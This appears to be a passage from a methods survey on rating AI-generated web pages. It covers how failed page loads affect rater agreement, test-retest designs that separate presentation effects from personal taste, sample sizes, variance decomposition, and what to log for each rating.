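The damage from missing fonts is usually less obvious. The browser substitutes another font, so the text stays readable, but the letters may be wider and push a heading onto a second line. Icons that come from a font can turn into empty squares or stray words.

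Yang and colleagues' automated judge deducts nothing for fonts that fail to load, or for other missing outside files that don't visibly break the page. For a broken image, it usually deducts half a point to one point out of eight, with the larger deduction for a main image. The deduction doesn't depend on why the image is missing, so a page loses as many points for a photograph that disappeared after the model wrote the page as for one the model invented. The researchers chose these deductions themselves, and none of the studies discussed in this section measured how much a missing photograph or font lowers human ratings.

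### How failures change measured agreement

Leaving out failed pages can make raters seem to agree less, because choosing between a working page and a blank one is about the easiest decision in the task. Suppose raters agree on 62.4% of pairs in which both pages load (the average rate for the mobile screens) and on 98% of pairs with one blank page. If a fifth of all pairs have one blank page, overall agreement is 69.5%. With the same judgments, kappa is 0.39 for the full set and 0.25 without the failures.

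The lower figure is better for studying taste, and the higher one for estimating how consistent votes would be on a site that shows people everything the models produce. Studies would be easier to compare if they reported the share of failed pages alongside whichever figure they use.

When both pages in a pair fail, agreement between raters depends on the answer options. Raters who can choose "both bad" will nearly always agree, while raters who have to pick a winner can only guess and will agree about half the time. If one page in six fails, both pages would fail in about 3% of pairs.

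Failures that come and go can lower agreement instead of raising it. Suppose page A wins 80% of votes when it loads and 5% when it appears blank:

| What the two raters see | Chance that they agree |
|---|---|
| A loads for both | 68% |
| A is blank for both | 90.5% |
| A loads for one and is blank for the other | 23% |

If page A loads for a random half of the raters, overall agreement is 51%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. A check before the study won't catch this problem if the page loads during the check. The researchers would need to record what loaded each time a rater opened the page.

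## How can a study separate presentation effects from differences in taste?

A study can separate presentation effects from differences in taste by having the same people judge the same pages twice, sometimes under the same presentation condition and sometimes under a different one. If people change their answers more often when the condition changes, the extra changes come from presentation. If people who see the same thing disagree with each other, and each person gives the same answer both times, their disagreement reflects taste. Nobody appears to have run the full experiment on generated pages, but psychologists have used its main parts to study faces and art.

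### The experiment, step by step

Suppose a study tests whether a narrow frame changes which page people prefer. Under condition X, raters open each live page at a width of 1,280 CSS pixels. Under condition Y, they open the same pages at 640 pixels.

1. Save each page with its fonts, images and scripts, and load these copies for every rater. In UXBench, Wang and colleagues stored their test sites as local files, which ruled out changes from outages, personalization and A/B tests (in which a live site shows different visitors different versions). If the AI model invented a link, it should stay broken in the copy.
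2. Choose pairs that range from close to one-sided. If all the pages are about equally good, taste will seem to matter more than it does in general.
3. Randomly assign each combination of rater and pair to one of four sequences: X then X, Y then Y, X then Y, or Y then X. Every rater should get all four sequences, and so should every pair.
4. Hold the second session several days later and hide the first answers. Keep everything else the same, including which page is on the left.
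5. Compare how often people repeat their choice when the condition stays the same with how often they do so when it changes.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) point out in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* that putting the same people in both conditions can create order and carryover effects. These would be hard to avoid in a comparison of screenshots and live pages. A rater who finds a dead checkout button on the live page will probably remember it when rating the screenshot later. For that comparison, it is safer to show each format to a separate group.

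### Why some raters repeat the same condition

People change their choices even when the display stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI-written text answers, then repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If the screen size had also changed between sessions, the other 32% might have looked like an effect of screen size.

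When a study asks participants to judge the same screens again, it has to hide their earlier choices. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, participants who explained their choices left 92.7% of them unchanged, but they could see their earlier votes, so we can't tell how consistently they would have judged the screens without seeing those votes.

Few studies measure retest agreement, which is how often a rater gives the same answer to the same item under the same condition. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count that found only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics reported retest agreement.

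Suppose the experiment on narrow frames gives these results:

| Whose two answers | Same condition | Different conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The same rater's | 80% agree | 70% agree |
| Two different raters' | 65% agree | 60% agree |

In the two sequences that repeat a condition, raters' second answers match their first 80% of the time on average, which gives the retest baseline. When the condition changes, agreement falls to 70%, so the estimated presentation effect is 10 percentage points. Using 100% agreement as the baseline would have tripled the estimate to 30 points.

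The gap has an exact meaning if a rater's slips in the two sessions are independent:

gap = average of (p_X − p_Y)²

Here p_X and p_Y are a rater's probabilities of choosing page A under the two conditions. A gap of 0.10 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.32 in that probability. It could also mean that one preference in ten reversed, from always choosing one page to always choosing the other, while the rest did not change.

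Because the formula squares the change, a small effect produces a much smaller gap. If every probability moved by 0.10, the gap would be one percentage point. Researchers who expect a small shift in one direction should instead compare each page's share of the vote under X and Y.

The other figures in the table describe taste. Two raters under the same condition agree 65% of the time, 15 points less than one rater agrees with themselves. That gap measures how much raters differ, in the same units as the presentation effect. Changing the condition lowers agreement between different raters by only five points, because this drop reflects only the changes that raters share. So about half of the 10-point presentation effect is common to all raters, and the rest varies from person to person.

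Memory could distort these results. A rater who recognizes a pair may repeat the earlier answer out of habit, and recognition is probably easier when the page looks exactly as it did before. Memory would then raise the baseline more than it raises the 70% figure, which would exaggerate the effect of presentation.

### How many judgments does it take?

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 80% and 70%, at the 5% significance level, a study needs about 290 judgments in each of two independent groups:

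n = 7.85 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. Each judgment here is a repeat (one rater answering twice about the same pair), so the study needs 580 repeats in total, or 1,160 votes. Detecting a one-point gap would take about 25,000 repeats in each group.

The formula assumes that the repeats are independent. They aren't if one person supplies many of them, because some people are more consistent than others. If each rater supplies m repeats, and the outcomes of two repeats by the same rater correlate at ρ, the study needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many repeats. With ten repeats per rater and a ρ of 0.05, it needs about 420 repeats instead of 290.

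Repeats on the same pair of pages have the same problem, since nearly everyone is consistent about a one-sided pair. Suppose ρ is 0.1 for repeats on the same pair. This would be the case if retest agreement varied between pairs with a standard deviation of about 13 points. If each group has its own set of pairs, the requirement depends heavily on how many pairs there are:

| Pairs in each group | Repeats needed in each group |
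|---|---|
| 10 | No number is enough |
| 40 | About 950 |
| 100 | About 370 |

Ten pairs, however many people judge them, can't provide more information than 100 independent repeats. Judd and colleagues describe the same limit for psychology experiments in general and suspect that many researchers are unaware of it. In one field they mention, the average study had 80 participants judging only 12 items.

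Both problems shrink if every rater and every pair contributes to both groups, as in the design above. A consistent rater then raises agreement in both groups by about the same amount, which has little effect on the gap between them. The study still needs many pairs, because the presentation effect probably varies between them. A breakpoint may ruin one page and leave another untouched. If the effect were the same for every pair, slightly fewer than 290 repeats per group would be enough.

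A study can include more pairs without giving each rater more work. In an example from Judd and colleagues, 30 people give 15 responses each. They could all judge the same 15 items, or they could split into three groups of ten, with each group judging a different 15. The second plan covers 45 items with the same number of responses, and ten people still judge each item.

Researchers also need to decide how small an effect is worth detecting. A difference can be statistically significant but too small for anyone to notice. In *Towards Determining the Smallest Effect Size of Interest for Visual Aesthetics*, Brühlmann (2023) had 249 people rate and compare screenshots of eight websites to find how far apart two aesthetics scores must be before people experience a difference. A similar study of generated pages would give researchers a minimum effect size to plan for.

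### Splitting the variance

When raters give scores, a mixed model can divide the variation in those scores among several sources. This is a statistical model that estimates average effects together with how much they vary between raters and between pages:

score = overall average + page + rater + condition + page×rater + page×condition + rater×condition + page×rater×condition + noise

An "×" marks an interaction, where the effect of one thing depends on another.

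| Term | Example | What it means for a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Page | Most people prefer one bakery page at any width | The quality difference it is trying to measure |
| Rater | One person gives everything high scores | Harmless if every rater scores every page |
| Condition | All pages score lower in a narrow frame | Scores from studies with different frames aren't comparable |
| Page×rater | One person likes dark pages, another light ones | Taste |
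| Page×condition | One page's menu covers its heading in a narrow frame | The ranking depends on the frame |
| Rater×condition | One person marks every page down in a narrow frame | That person seems stricter under one condition |
| Page×rater×condition | The covered heading bothers only some people | Part of the presentation effect is personal |
| Noise | A slip of attention | More ratings average it out |

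The model follows Judd and colleagues and is written in the R programming language as `score ~ condition + (condition | rater) + (condition | page) + (condition | rater:page)`. For votes, a logistic version uses the same terms to predict the odds of choosing page A.

When a large panel sees every page under the same condition, only the page×condition term can make the ranking under Y differ from the ranking under X. Suppose ten raters give page A an average of 7.0 and page B an average of 6.5 in the wide frame. In the narrow frame, every rater takes half a point off each page, so the averages fall to 6.5 and 6.0. One rater who dislikes narrow frames takes another two points off each page, which lowers the averages to 6.3 and 5.8. A still leads by half a point. But if the narrow frame also makes A's menu cover its heading, and this lowers A's average by another 0.8 points, A falls to 5.5 and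 B leads.

This no longer holds if the pages are shown under different conditions. If raters see A in a narrow frame and B in a wide one, the condition and rater×condition terms can also change how A and B rank.

#### What the second session adds

The model can separate taste from noise only if each person rates the same page more than once. With a single rating, a low score could come from a lasting dislike or a careless moment. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) has the same limitation in automated essay scoring. It had 14,400 scores but only one for each combination of conditions, so it couldn't separate the most complex interaction from error.

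Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, had 95 women rate 100 abstract artworks and 100 men's faces, then repeat the ratings a week later. About half rated according to their own taste, with these results:

| Source of variation | Abstract art | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taste (picture) | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Personal taste (picture×rater) | 46.5% | 25.7% |
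| Some raters score everything higher | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Session and its interactions | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| Noise | 22.6% | 18.2% |

The second session made it possible to separate stable personal taste from noise. Together they accounted for 69% of the variation in ratings of the artworks, and about two thirds of that was stable personal taste. As with ratings of web pages, averaging hid these differences. The artworks' average scores were very reliable (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistent a group's scores are, was 0.92), even though individual raters' scores correlated at only about 0.2.

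#### More raters or more conditions?

Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, uses the size of each term to predict how well a result would hold up with other raters or conditions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial, applies it to scores from automated judges. In its simulated data, repeated runs with one model and one prompt agreed closely (alpha of 0.91 to 0.94). But the generalizability coefficient, which measures from 0 to 1 how well a ranking would carry over to other models and prompts, was only 0.74. Five runs raised it to 0.78, while four runs spread over two models and two prompts raised it to 0.88.

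Human panels can have the same problem. Suppose the page variance is 1.0, page×rater is 1.0, page×condition is 0.3, and noise is 0.8. If each rater scores every page once under one condition, the coefficient is

1.0 / (1.0 + 0.3/conditions + 1.0/raters + 0.8/raters).

| Design | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| 10 raters, one condition | 0.68 |
| 100 raters, one condition | 0.76 |
| 10 raters, five in each of two conditions | 0.75 |

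With these numbers, splitting ten raters between two screen sizes improves the ranking almost as much as adding 90 raters, because a bigger panel averages out taste and noise but not the page×condition term.

Variance estimates can be very rough when they are based on few examples. With only three models, Kishore's 95% interval for how much models differed in severity ran from 0.02 to 4.14. Two screen sizes are too few to estimate how much ratings vary across screen sizes in general, so a study that uses only two should report the difference in ratings between them. It can still estimate the page×condition term well if it has many pages.

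*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) ran its analysis on synthetic data that contained no effect of the measuring instrument, to see how large an effect the method would report anyway. A study of presentation could run the same check with simulated ratings that don't depend on the screen.

### Which condition should define the ground truth?

The coefficient of 0.68 above was calculated as if both screen sizes were equally acceptable ways to judge a page. If a benchmark specifies the wide frame as the correct one, the page×condition term becomes part of what the benchmark is trying to measure, and the coefficient for the same ten raters rises to 0.88. Kishore's simulated coefficient likewise rises from 0.93 to 0.98 when the claim covers only the three models tested. The higher coefficient is valid in each case, but only for the narrower claim.

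Raters should judge pages under the conditions in which people will use them if their labels are meant to predict which page those people will prefer. Suppose page A wins 60% of votes on desktops and 40% on phones. If 70% of visitors use phones and the rest use desktops, A's weighted share is 46%, so B is the better choice. A study run only on desktops would pick A, however consistent its raters were.

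Others prefer a fixed setting because they can repeat it. If a leaderboard lets voters use their own devices, its results will change as those devices change, and a new model's score may rise for reasons unrelated to its pages. Wang and colleagues froze the UXBench sites so that differences in score would come from the models being tested, not the environment.

A fixed setting can also be realistic, so these positions conflict less than they seem to. Researchers can find out how people will view the pages, choose one or two typical settings, and keep them fixed. A live page in a 390-pixel viewport, with saved photographs and a set task, is as repeatable as a desktop screenshot. The main danger is using only one setting. If developers train models on votes from a 1,280-pixel screen, those votes won't reflect failures that appear on phones. Reporting phone and desktop results separately would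 reveal these failures.

#### Separate labels for appearance and use

Some of the argument about ground truth goes away if a study collects two labels. In Chen, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Paper2Web*, four AI models turned research papers into websites, both from scratch and with a popular template. People scored the results separately for interactivity and aesthetics. The averages across the four models moved in opposite directions:

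| How the models built the sites | Interactivity | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 2.11 | 2.31 |
| With a template | 1.56 | 2.55 |

The template lowered the interactivity score and raised the aesthetics score for every model. A single overall score would have hidden part of this trade-off, and whether the template raised or lowered that score would have depended on how much weight each rater gave to aesthetics.

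Separate human labels for visual quality and interaction can also show where an automated judge is weaker. Wang and colleagues collected such labels for LiveEvalBench, and the judge matched the majority of three annotators on 88.7% of verdicts about visual quality and 83.0% of verdicts about interaction. With only 70 projects, the difference could be due to chance.

Raters should judge a page's appearance before using it, because frustration with a page can make it look worse. They should judge ease of use only after trying a task, since the usability ratings that Thielsch and colleagues collected from screenshots didn't predict how well people did on the live sites. Anyone who needs a single ranking can combine the ratings using stated weights.

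### When should disagreement stay in the data?

A majority vote gives an 11–9 split and a 20–0 result the same label. This does little harm if the question has a right answer, such as whether a button works, or if most of the disagreement is noise, but it discards useful information when people have stable preferences that differ.

An even split can come from random answers or from stable differences in taste. Twenty people tossing coins would split about 10–10, and so would ten people who love dark themes and ten who hate them. If asked again, the coin-tossers would repeat their answers about half the time, while the others would nearly always do so. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* compares how consistently people agree with themselves and with each other. When people rated how dominant faces looked, their own two sets of ratings correlated at 0.62, but different people's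 ratings correlated at only 0.37. For gender, the figures were 0.87 and 0.79. A majority label would therefore lose much more information about dominance than about gender.

Some evidence suggests that preferences about generated interfaces are stable too. The 13 participants who explained their choices in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* tended to give the same kinds of reasons for different requests. When the researchers divided the requests into random halves, participants' emphasis on readability over visual polish correlated at 0.92 between the halves. Their preference for light or dark themes was less stable, at 0.53. These figures describe people's explanations, which may be more consistent than their choices. But the researchers also built a system that predicted a new user's preferences from eight comparisons, and 12 new users preferred the interfaces it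 selected to those from every alternative tested.

Treating higher agreement as a sign of better labels is also risky. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), which examines video labeling, warns that higher agreement can mean either less arbitrary variation or a loss of meaningful differences between annotators. Researchers also can't remove personal taste just by rewording the question. Leder and colleagues told the other half of their participants to rate the pictures as people in general would. With this instruction, personal taste fell from 74% to 68% of all taste for the artworks, and from 36% to 27% for the faces.

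A reward model can learn from the split itself. If a share q of raters prefers page A, the training procedure can minimize

−q log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − q) log σ(r_B − r_A),

where r_A and r_B are the pages' scores and σ is the same function as in the earlier training formula. For an 11–9 split, the best gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. A majority label would instead push the scores apart for as long as training continued. The split should come from a single condition, because pooled votes from phones and desktops can make a layout problem look like a difference in taste.

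Whichever method they choose, researchers should store each person's answer, because they can't recover individual votes from a majority result.

### What to log for each rating

Researchers can use logs to check whether two people who disagreed had seen the same thing, and to study how people reached their answers. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), people compared pairs of text responses. Those who reread a response were more likely to agree with others, while those who went back and forth between the two at least twice were more likely to disagree, perhaps because the choice was close. Gao and colleagues recorded time and clicks on live generated sites through ordinary server logs, so collecting such data doesn't require special equipment.

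| Part of the rating | What to record |
|---|---|
| Rater and task | Anonymous rater ID, session number, exact question, instructions and answer options |
| Page | The original request, the model, the date it wrote the page, and an ID for the exact saved files |
| Format | Screenshot or live page; for a screenshot, its dimensions, the delay before capture, and whether the software scrolled first |
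| Screen | Viewport width and height, pixel density, zoom, default text size, device and browser |
| Position | Which page was on the left and which one the rater opened first |
| Loading | Files that failed, script errors, when each page appeared, and a screenshot taken at the moment of the vote |
| Time | When both pages were ready, when the rater voted, and how long the tab was in the background |
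| Actions | How far the rater scrolled, what the rater clicked, and each switch between pages |
| Answer | The original choice, including ties and strength of preference, and any change before submission |
| Automated judge, if any | Model version, date, prompt, settings and full output |
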